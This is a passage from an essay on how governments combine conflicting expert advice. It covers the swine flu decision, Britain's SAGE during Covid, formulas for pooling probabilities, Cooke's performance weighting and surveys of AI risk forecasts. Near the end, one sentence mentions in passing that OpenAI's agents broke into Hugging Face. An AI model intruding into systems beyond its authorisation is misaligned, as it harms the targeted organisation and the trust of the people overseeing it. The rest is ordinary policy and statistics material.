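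Most of the advisers had privately thought that no pandemic was the most likely outcome, so the fact that none came doesn't prove their advice wrong. Neustadt and Fineberg criticize how officials reached the decision. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, they argue that experts who must each give a probability will find out where they disagree and have to explain why. They expected doctors to resist, so they offered Alexander's question as a substitute: what evidence would make the government change course, and to what? They also wanted scientists from outside the small field of flu research to check the reasoning. Some of the scientists involved did reluctantly give probabilities for a colleague's academic study.

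Sencer and Donald Millar, who ran the program under him, defend the choice in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They point out that officials feared the disease would spread faster than anyone could organize vaccination. In 1918, several months had passed between an early outbreak in Kansas and the main wave, so a quiet spring did not show that the danger was over. They argue that it is better to overreact when lives are at stake, but concede that the decision to start vaccinating based on the Fort Dix outbreak alone deserves serious debate. They also say the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic. That is hard to reconcile with Sencer's memo, which lists the 1918 death toll as its second fact.

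### How Britain's modelers agreed on a range

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) brings together scientists suited to a particular crisis. It met 105 times during the Covid pandemic, under the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty. SAGE issues a single agreed view. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, traces this practice to a review of the 2009 flu pandemic, which recommended giving ministers "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

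Much of SAGE's evidence came from SPI-M-O, a subgroup of infectious disease modelers. Teams from several universities brought their own estimates to its meetings, and these varied because the teams used different models and data. Members compared and challenged the estimates and then combined them, at first mostly through discussion and later with statistical methods as well. SPI-M-O (2020) explained that it did not rely on one model because every data source was uncertain.

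The best-known product was a range for R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. In mid-September 2020 SPI-M-O put it between 1.1 and 1.4 for the United Kingdom. That may look precise, but small differences compound. If one round of infection takes about five days, infections grow over six weeks by a factor of

R^(42/5),

which is a little over 2 for R = 1.1 and about 17 for R = 1.4. The Office for National Statistics estimated that about 1 person in 500 in England had the virus in late September and about 1 in 85 in early November. That is nearly a sixfold rise and implies an R of about 1.2, so the modelers' range was accurate. It was also too wide to tell a minister whether hospitals would be busy or overwhelmed. Ministers may not have grasped how much the difference mattered, because Vallance had written in his notes that July that the prime minister, Boris Johnson,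 "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times".

The range showed ministers how unsure the modelers were about the speed of the epidemic, but not which scientists disagreed with SAGE's conclusions. Hallett found that the minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally recorded how confident the group was. Vallance and Whitty tried to describe the spread of opinion when they briefed Johnson, and officials from government departments could listen to SAGE's debates. But anyone who relied on the minutes alone could think every expert agreed. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist who belonged to SPI-M-O, thought this gave ministers too few options and steered them toward one.

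The scientists did argue among themselves. Angela McLean, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that part of her job at SAGE was to challenge other people's evidence, as any scientist would. But they were partly arguing with people they already knew. Leon Danon, another member, said that modelers from two London institutions dominated SPI-M-O and that this made its advice less robust.

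The modelers also tried to guess what politicians would tolerate. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist at one of those institutions, told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because he wasn't sure such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers soon began telling the public they were "following the science", and used some version of the phrase at half of their press conferences between mid-March and mid-April. If advisers drop an option because they expect ministers to dislike it, and ministers then say they are only following the advice, nobody has properly considered that option.

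### The prime minister hears both sides

By September 2020 infections were rising again, and SAGE's scientists wanted a "circuit breaker", a lockdown of two or three weeks. On 20 September Johnson held what the Inquiry calls a "challenge" meeting with scientists who disagreed. Sunetra Gupta, an Oxford epidemiologist, wanted to protect old and frail people while others lived more normally. Carl Heneghan, an Oxford professor of evidence-based medicine, also favored targeted measures and doubted that the figures justified broad ones. Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, described his country's lighter approach. Edmunds called for tough restrictions at once.

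Three of the four therefore favored lighter measures, while most of SAGE leaned toward stricter ones, so the panel did not reflect the balance of scientific opinion. Still, it was reasonable for a prime minister who might close much of the economy to hear the best case against doing so.

The dispute depended on two questions that evidence could at least partly answer. One was whether a government could keep the virus away from vulnerable people while it spread among everyone else, and the other was how much immunity the population already had. A large survey that summer had found antibodies in only about 6% of adults in England, but Gupta thought antibody tests missed much of the immunity. With a written note of these two questions, Johnson would have known what to ask next. McLean, who also attended, did not remember him saying anything in response to the call for a circuit breaker, according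 to *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*.

SAGE met the next day and listed five measures for ministers to consider: a circuit breaker, working from home, a ban on visiting other households, the closure of pubs, restaurants and gyms, and online teaching at universities. On 22 September Johnson adopted only one of the five, telling people to work from home if they could. He ordered pubs and restaurants to close at 10 p.m. rather than shut completely.

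It's hard to say how much the dissenters influenced Johnson, because the Treasury was opposed as well. A briefing paper that month advised the finance minister, Rishi Sunak, to "push back strongly" against a circuit breaker, calling its economic effects catastrophic. Hallett notes that the paper did not analyse what would happen to the economy without one. SAGE did not cover economics, and there was no equivalent group that did, so Johnson had to weigh agreed scientific advice against an untested economic warning.

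The second lockdown began on 5 November. According to the Inquiry's summary, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), Johnson repeatedly changed his mind that autumn and should have ordered a circuit breaker in late September or early October. The summary also says that ministers may reject scientific advice but must clearly understand their reasons for doing so and the consequences.

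To justify the November lockdown, the government showed the public a chart of several models' scenarios for the winter, the worst of which peaked at about 4,000 deaths a day. The scenarios estimated what might happen without new measures, and they were already out of date. The press treated the highest curve as a forecast and attacked the modelers when deaths stayed far below it. A range is safer to publish if the government explains what each number represents. Without that explanation, SAGE might conclude that it should have shown only one curve.

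### A contest of signatures

On 4 October, two weeks after the challenge meeting, Gupta published the Great Barrington Declaration with Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard. It proposed "focused protection", under which people at low risk would live normally and build up immunity through infection while society shielded those at high risk. Ten days later, opponents published the John Snow Memorandum in *The Lancet*, a medical journal. They argued that vulnerable people made up as much as 30% of the population in some regions and that no country could isolate so many of them. They also saw no evidence that infection gave lasting immunity.

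Both sides collected signatures online. The declaration eventually claimed more than 900,000, including about 60,000 from people who described themselves as scientists or doctors. The memorandum claimed about 7,000, from researchers and health professionals. On these figures, the declaration had more than eight times as many expert signatures as the memorandum.

The signature counts are almost no evidence of what experts believed. Signatories of the declaration chose their own job titles, and journalists soon found a "Dr Johnny Bananas" among the doctors. More fundamentally, neither total could be turned into a percentage even if every name were real, because many millions of people worldwide work in medicine or science and nobody counted those who read a text and declined to sign it. The declaration also invited the general public to sign, and its larger publicity campaign may have brought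 in more doctors too.

Looking only at eminent signatories does not settle the matter either. John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist who had criticized lockdowns, compared the original signatories and found many highly cited scientists on both sides. A minister could tell from the two lists that neither position was confined to a few cranks, but ten names on each would have been enough for that. A random sample of epidemiologists, answering separate questions about immunity, shielding and lockdowns, would have been far more informative. Similarly, policymakers would have learned far more from a random sample of AI scientists than from the open letters AI scientists wrote about SB 1047.

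### What the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended

The Inquiry criticized groupthink most strongly in its first report, published in July 2024, which covered the years before the pandemic. It found that ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not questioned it enough, and that advisers lacked the freedom to dissent. Britain had prepared mainly for a flu pandemic, and few people in the system had asked what would happen if the next disease behaved differently. The Inquiry recommended regular use of red teams, groups of people from outside government charged with finding the faults in a plan.

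Hallett was gentler about SAGE in November 2025. She concluded that its consensus approach had worked on balance, and that recording every variation of opinion would have been unrealistic in a fast-moving crisis. The difference between the two reports makes sense, because a red team can spend months challenging a plan for a future pandemic, while SAGE sometimes had to advise within days.

She still wanted minutes to record how confident the group is, along with the main uncertainties and their causes. Advisers should also set out a range of options, which might have prevented the delay in studying lockdowns. She recommended an open register of experts, so that chairs would rely less on people they already knew, and routine publication of both scientific and economic advice. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) had called publication the best protection against groupthink, because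 it invites outsiders to explain why the advice is wrong.

BBC News reported that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser in 2020, rejected Hallett's account and accused the Inquiry of rewriting history. He said the experts had been "completely wrong" on most of the big questions early that year and had advised against serious restrictions. He has his own reputation to defend, since the Inquiry also criticized him. But his complaint raises a problem for Hallett's favorable verdict on consensus, because a group can efficiently reach a consensus that is mistaken.

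The UK government (2026) responded to the second report in March 2026. The Government Office for Science had already changed its internal guidance so that SAGE's papers and minutes will be published as soon as practicable in a future emergency. In 2020 the government released the first minutes only at the end of May, more than four months after SAGE's first meeting.

### The case for speaking with one voice

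Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, gave the Inquiry the best argument for a single agreed view. If advisers offered a prime minister several opinions, he said, the prime minister would ask which person to listen to. The country would then follow one scientist's judgment instead of a view that many scientists had tested. A minister can also pick the expert whose advice is most convenient, which is worse.

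Graham Medley, the other chair of SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching agreement added at most two days. In mid-March 2020, when infections were doubling about every three or four days, a two-day delay meant roughly 40% to 60% more infections. It was still far shorter than the six weeks between SAGE's advice in September and the November lockdown, when the scientists were waiting for the politicians.

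The events of that autumn only partly support Van-Tam. SAGE gave Johnson a single line, and he still sought out other scientists. But because the advice was agreed, anyone could compare SAGE's list with what he had done once the government published the minutes of the 21 September meeting three weeks later. The leader of the opposition called for a circuit breaker the day after they were published. If the minutes had recorded a dozen conflicting opinions, Johnson could have found one to match almost any policy.

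A group can recommend one course of action and still reveal how divided it is. Before the discussion, each member could write down how likely they think the danger is, and the secretary could attach the anonymous figures to the recommendation. Members could also state what evidence would make them change the recommendation. A minister would then have one recommendation to follow or reject, would find it harder to pick an expert with a convenient view, and would know whether members thought the probability of danger was nearer 2% or 20%.

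The EU's scientific panel on AI could attach such figures to its alerts. If the members also said which test result would make them withdraw an alert, the AI Office would know which test to order first.

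## Formulas for combining expert estimates

If an advisory panel did attach its members' probabilities to its advice, someone would still have to combine them into a single figure that a minister could use. This step is called aggregation, and the choice of formula can change the result by a factor of several hundred, even when every expert's estimate stays the same.

### One panel, four answers

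Suppose a ministry asks five scientists how likely AI agents are to cause a disaster of a stated size within ten years, and they answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%.

The median is the middle answer, 5%. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights it is

(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 60) / 5 = 17.2%.

The logarithmic pool averages the experts' log-odds instead. An expert who gives a probability p has log-odds of

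ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is zero at 50% and negative below it. The five scientists' log-odds are −6.91, −4.60, −2.94, −1.39 and 0.41. They average −3.09, which converts back to about 4.4%.

Extremizing means multiplying the pooled log-odds by a factor above 1, which moves the probability away from 50%. A factor of 2.5 changes log-odds of −3.09 to −7.71, a probability of about 0.045%. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $172 billion under the linear pool and about $450 million after extremizing.

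| Rule | All five experts | Without the 60% expert | Without the 0.1% expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 17.2% | 6.5% | 21.5% |
| Median | 5% | 3% | 12.5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.4% | 1.9% | 10.6% |
| Logarithmic pool, extremized by 2.5 | 0.045% | 0.005% | 0.48% |

Under any of the first three rules, dropping one scientist changes the answer by less than a factor of three. Switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool changes it by a factor of almost four, and extremizing gives an answer nearly 400 times lower than the linear pool does. An official who chooses the rule after seeing the estimates can therefore more or less choose the result, so a ministry should choose the rule before asking for estimates.

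### When each rule is justified

The linear pool suits an official who thinks that one of the experts is right but cannot tell which. If each has one chance in five of being right, the combined probability is exactly 17.2%. The highest estimates dominate, and the 60% estimate alone contributes 12 of the 17.2 percentage points. That is reasonable if nobody has a good argument for dismissing the expert who gave it. But if the experts have reached similar views from separate evidence, the linear pool's result is not extreme enough, because the formula does not account for how they corroborate one another.

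The logarithmic pool handles new evidence more consistently than the linear pool. Suppose a test result triples everyone's odds. The ministry can ask the experts to revise their estimates and then pool them, or it can pool the old estimates and then triple the pooled odds. With the logarithmic pool, both methods give 12.1%. With the linear pool, the first gives 28% and the second gives 38%.

The logarithmic pool's drawback is that one extremely confident expert can shift it a lot. If the least worried scientist had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the logarithmic pool would have fallen from 4.4% to 1.8%, while the linear pool would hardly have moved. A single estimate of exactly zero makes the whole logarithmic pool zero, so if an official entered LeCun's "zero concerns" about human extinction as a probability of 0%, the pooled answer would be 0% even if everyone else had said 99%.

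The median is a sensible choice when the ministry doesn't know the experts well, because one wild or dishonest answer can't move it far. But it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried experts are. It would still be 5% if the two highest estimates had been 6% and 7%, or if both had been 99%.

Extremizing makes sense when experts hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose all five experts started at 50% and each then saw one independent piece. Someone who had seen all five pieces would add up the five log-odds, which equals multiplying their average by 5. If all five experts had seen the same evidence, the right factor would be 1. A factor of 2.5 is a guess between these cases. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team used extremizing when it won a forecasting tournament run by US intelligence, but that team could fit the factor to hundreds of questions with known outcomes.

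The assumption that everyone started at 50% matters even more. Suppose the scientists had all started at 1%, because disasters on this scale are rare. Their pooled 4.4% would then mean the evidence had, on balance, made them more worried. Extremizing by 2.5 from that starting point would raise the estimate to about 31%, instead of cutting it to 0.045%. Nobody knows what starting point AI scientists share, if any, so extremizing is very hard to defend for a question like this.

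### Scoring the experts before weighting them

All these calculations gave the five scientists equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for giving experts unequal weights, which he calls the classical model. It is a form of structured expert judgment, a formal procedure for eliciting, scoring and combining experts' estimates. *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2016) sets out the steps.

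The analysts first write seed questions about the experts' own field. The analysts know the answers or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low one that the expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. The experts answer the questions the ministry cares about in the same way.

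The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Let p₁ to p₄ be those shares, and s₁ to s₄ the shares that actually occur over N seed questions. The mismatch is

2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analysts get it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. For example, suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. Two of the true answers fall outside the first expert's ranges, one on each side, and the other eight split evenly above and below the expert's middle numbers, which gives a score of 0.83. Six fall outside the second expert's ranges, three on each side, and the other four split evenly, which gives a score of about 0.002.

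A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges. For each question the analysts take a scale wide enough to include everyone's numbers and the true answer, plus a margin, usually 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of that scale covered by an expert's interval k, the information score for the question is

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ),

and the analysts average it over the questions. Information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of three, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands. Experts who are often wrong therefore can't make up for it by sounding certain.

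The analysts then multiply each expert's two scores. Anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets a weight of zero, and the analysts scale the other weights to add up to one. They choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. The cut-off also ensures that experts maximize their weight in the long run by saying what they really believe. The combined forecast is a linear pool with unequal weights.

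Those weights may offend eminent people. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that how well experts forecast does not correlate with their citations or status. A chair who used the method on AI might have to tell a Turing Award winner that their estimate was given zero weight.

### Does the weighting help?

The true answers to the ministry's own questions usually become known decades later, if ever. Researchers therefore test the method on the seed questions, using most of them to set the weights and the rest to score the result. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports this test for 33 professional studies on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two were equally good. In about a third of the studies, one version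 of the method gave all the weight to a single expert.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less well calibrated than the equal-weight ones, but their ranges were much narrower. A statistician would normally reject the claim that an individual expert was calibrated for about three-quarters of the experts.

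Other researchers have found weaker evidence for performance weights. The decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recomputed the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng applied the same test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage, but it disappeared when they extended the sample to 40.

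Cooke replies that removing one question at a time penalizes the experts who did well on it. Suppose one expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another thinks 20%. Ten tosses give five of each, so the two experts deserve equal weight. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the weighted forecast gives the missing tail a 32% chance instead of 50%. The bias is real, but it does not show how large the true advantage is.

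Critics also suspected that differences between experts were mostly due to chance. Cooke and his co-authors tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts. If the critics were right, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffles, while chance alone would produce two or three such cases. They still expected that chance could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

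Neither test can show that an expert who does well on seed questions will do well on a question about the distant future. Cooke also helped write both favorable comparisons, so independent replication would be more informative than another study from the same group.

The most common way to combine experts' estimates is to average their best guesses. Cooke and colleagues found that the typical error of this method was 1.65 times that of their most elaborate weighted forecast and 1.46 times that of a forecast that used full ranges and equal weights. (They call the first difference a 65% reduction in error, but it is a reduction of about 39%.) Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining these with equal weights. This approach may be more useful to a ministry than elaborate weighting, because it needs no seed questions and gives no expert a weight of zero.

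The proper way to combine experts' ranges is to average their probabilities, not the endpoints. Suppose one expert is 90% sure a quantity is between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure it is between 10 and 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely.

The full method also takes time and skilled staff. Cooke and his co-authors admit that officials are unlikely to adopt the method if they cannot explain it to their superiors. The US Defense Intelligence Agency began using experts' probabilities in its work in 1976, then dropped them a few years later because nobody had validated them.

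### The ice-sheet elicitation of 2019

Climate scientists used Cooke's method to estimate the effect of the fast-moving ice that the IPCC had left out of its 2007 range for sea-level rise. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) combined the estimates of 22 ice-sheet specialists, according to the University of Bristol, which led the work. Michael Oppenheimer had been one of the critics of the 2007 report.

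The team split its question about sea level by ice sheet (Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica) and, within each, by process (snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea). *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reproduces one of the questions, about how many millimeters each process in Greenland would add by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C. The specialists also answered 16 seed questions.

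In that hot scenario, the weighted forecast was that the ice sheets would add 51 centimeters to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimeters. Once the team included warmer seawater and melting glaciers, there was a 5% chance that the total rise would exceed two meters, more than twice the upper value in the IPCC's previous assessment. The team also allowed for the possibility that high ice loss from one sheet would coincide with high loss from another, which raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

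An engineer could use these figures, and the IPCC drew on them for the low-confidence line in its 2021 projections, but nobody will be able to check them for decades. Cooke's group also calculated the weights using each of the 560 possible sets of 13 from the 16 seed questions. Eight specialists received some weight on at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from none to all, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and his co-authors conclude that such tests validate the general method but "not a specific PW [performance-weighted] combination".

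Researchers had already disagreed about which formula to use for expert estimates about ice. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal had reanalyzed an earlier survey of the same kind by averaging the endpoints of the experts' ranges. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments*" by testing endpoint averaging on the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke later used. In 18 of them, the results were so badly calibrated that a standard test would reject them.

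### The Covid-19 Forecast Hub

Epidemic forecasters learn within weeks whether their predictions were right, so they can test a combined forecast much more thoroughly. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts set up the Covid-19 Forecast Hub to collect weekly predictions from anyone willing to submit them. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports 110 models and more than 92 million predictions by May 2022. The organizers combined the models' predictions into one forecast, called an ensemble, which the CDC published. At first they averaged the predictions, but from late July 2020 they used the median.

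Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models over 79 weeks, counting the ensemble and a naive baseline that assumed deaths would stay where they were. They used the weighted interval score, in which lower is better. For each range that a model gives, the score is

width + (2/α) × distance by which the truth falls outside,

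where α is the probability that the model assigns to the truth falling outside. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance to 40 to 60 deaths and 30 people die. The score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. With a 95% range, each death outside it would add 40 points instead of 4, so false confidence is expensive. The weighted interval score combines such scores for many ranges with the error of the middle estimate.

On a scale where the baseline scores 1 and lower is better, the ensemble came first with 0.61, just ahead of the best single model at 0.63. It made the best prediction less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. A health department that cannot know in advance which model will do well next month should prefer that consistency.

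But the ensemble did poorly when the epidemic changed direction, predicting too few deaths while they were rising and too many while they were falling. Forecasts of infections were worse. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that the ranges meant to contain the true number 95% of the time did so less than half the time as the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew. The CDC stopped publishing forecasts of infections in December 2021.

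Forecasters could use positive tests as an early signal of deaths, but they had no comparable signal for infections. Most infection models either projected the recent trend or adjusted too slowly when it changed. Combining forecasts cancels errors in different directions, but it can't remove an error that all the models share.

Weighting the models by past performance gave mixed results. Lopez and colleagues report that the Hub's own weighted ensemble of infection forecasts did not beat the simple median. In *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) applied Cooke's method to 22 of the models that forecast deaths. A standard test would reject the calibration of the CDC's ensemble in 12 of 49 states, and that of the Cooke-weighted ensemble in none. But the team set the weights and scored the results on the same year's data, which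 favors the weighted ensemble. Even so, the CDC's ensemble had the higher median score when calibration was combined with the narrowness of the forecasts.

The two groups also disagreed about the individual models. Cramer and colleagues found that most of them beat the naive baseline, while Colonna and colleagues found that most did not. The two studies covered different periods and used different scores. A ministry that plans to rank AI forecasters should therefore announce its scoring rule in advance, along with its pooling rule.

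### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Economists have long compared ways of combining forecasts. Clemen (1989) reviewed more than 200 studies and found that a plain average often did better than more complex weighting schemes. Aiolfi, Capistrán and Timmermann (2010), in *Forecast Combinations*, found that an equal-weight average of forecasters' survey answers beat the best statistical models for most of the economic variables they tried.

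*Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) tested many weighting schemes on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. For growth and unemployment, only a few did better than the simple average. The evidence for the schemes was stronger for inflation, but when researchers try many schemes, some will beat the average by chance.

Weights have to be estimated from past forecasts, which may be a poor guide. A forecaster who did well for five years may have been lucky, and one who predicted a calm economy well may do badly in a crisis. An equal average avoids the risk of favoring the wrong forecaster, but loses any accuracy that would come from giving the best one more weight.

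This can be consistent with Cooke's results. Professional economic forecasters see the same statistics and have broadly similar skills, so weighting them differently gains little. But in the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analyzed, the best expert's calibration score was typically hundreds of thousands of times higher than the worst expert's. Unequal weights help when experts differ that much and enough questions have been resolved to measure the difference.

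### AI capability claims and the conditions for pooling

The formulas can only combine answers to the same question. The numbers in the warnings of autumn 2026 mostly refer to different events, so their average would not be an estimate of any single event.

Weights based on performance also need many resolved questions. For claims about the near future, a ministry could write its own questions, asking scientists to give ranges for next spring's scores on named tests, the length of software task the best model will complete, the number of incidents companies will report to California under SB 53, and the share of businesses that will say they use AI. Twenty such questions would take a few months to resolve and would show which scientists judge their own uncertainty well.

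The mix of seed questions would influence which experts got the most weight, though. Machine-learning engineers might do better on questions about test scores, and economists on questions about business adoption. If the ministry then used those weights for a question about catastrophe, choosing the seed questions would have much the same effect as choosing the panel.

Pooling also requires errors that are at least partly independent. Suppose that each expert's error has variance V and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of an equal average of n experts is then

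V × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Suppose each expert's estimate has error variance V, and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, averaging five experts' estimates cuts the variance to a fifth of V. If ρ is 0.5, averaging five cuts it to 60% of V, averaging a hundred cuts it to 50.5%, and adding more experts can never bring it below half. For AI scientists ρ is unknown, but it could be high, because many of them extrapolate from the same trends.

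Forecasts of next year's AI test scores come fairly close to meeting these conditions, and a ministry could pool them with a median or an equal-weight linear pool. Forecasts of an AI takeover or a rapid feedback loop in AI research don't, because they have no close precedents to serve as seed questions and they concern the kind of turning point at which the Covid ensemble did worst. If AI starts to speed up its own development, or if developers run short of data, everyone who extended the old trend will be wrong in the same direction.

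On such questions, a minister would learn more from the five original estimates than from any pooled number. A minister who sees estimates of 0.1% and 60% can ask the two scientists what each knows that the other does not.

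## How forecasts about AI have scored

An official with two conflicting estimates can also check how accurate the same people's earlier forecasts were. Alvin Goldman considered this the most promising kind of evidence, and enough forecasts about AI have now reached their target dates for several groups to score them.

### What 2,778 researchers expected

The forecasts that officials hear most often come from AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues, about 15% of those contacted. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave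 a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060.

The date depends heavily on how the team asked. Some respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and theirs was 34 years away. A separate group, asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, gave a date of 2116. That is almost 70 years after the 2047 date for tasks, though machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) notes that fitting the curves and combining them also require judgement. Prediction markets and models based on computing power give earlier dates for human-level AI, mostly in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

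Respondents' answers about extinction were inconsistent. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group was asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Opinions also varied widely. On a related question, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, and one in ten gave at least 25%.

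An official can fairly cite these figures to show that worry about extinction is common among AI researchers, but their value as forecasts is more doubtful. In 2023 the respondents thought AI would need about 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve a famous open problem. AI solved one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, after three years.

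### The persuasion tournament

Many questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had early deadlines, which made them easier to score. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. They answered 172 questions and spent months trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%.

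The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the organizers' scores for the first 38 questions to come due. Four of them were about how AI would do on difficult tests.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
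| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The last column shows how strongly each result favors the specialists. All four results depended on how fast language models improved after 2022. If they amount to a single test, the evidence favors the specialists by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results were independent, so 3 to 1 is probably closer to the truth.

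The specialists did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters seem to expect little change in general, which makes their forecasts accurate on many subjects but not on AI. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The typical participant did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend.

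The institute also checked whether the participants who forecast the near future best were more or less worried about the distant future. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so neither camp had a clearly better track record. This is the most direct test of the question so far, but it included so few questions about AI that the institute could have missed a weak link.

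### A panel that answers every month

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys 339 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Philip Tetlock and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of the superintelligence view, helped write its founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

The ninth round, in May and June 2026, was about harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe means that more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years, and rapid progress means AI that at least matches the best humans at mental and physical work. Even in the rapid case, the figure for 2030 was 1%, far below the most alarming warnings of that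 autumn. The panel answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its estimates may have risen since.

Forecasters thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as causes. These forecasts do little to support Yoshua Bengio's view over Yann LeCun's, because LeCun also expects badly engineered systems to fail.

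The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier errors. In the eighth round, they expected faster progress than the experts did on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The tenth round was about benefits, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* includes a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the possible results of rapid progress. A minister who quotes only the panel's risk figures leaves out much of what its members expect.

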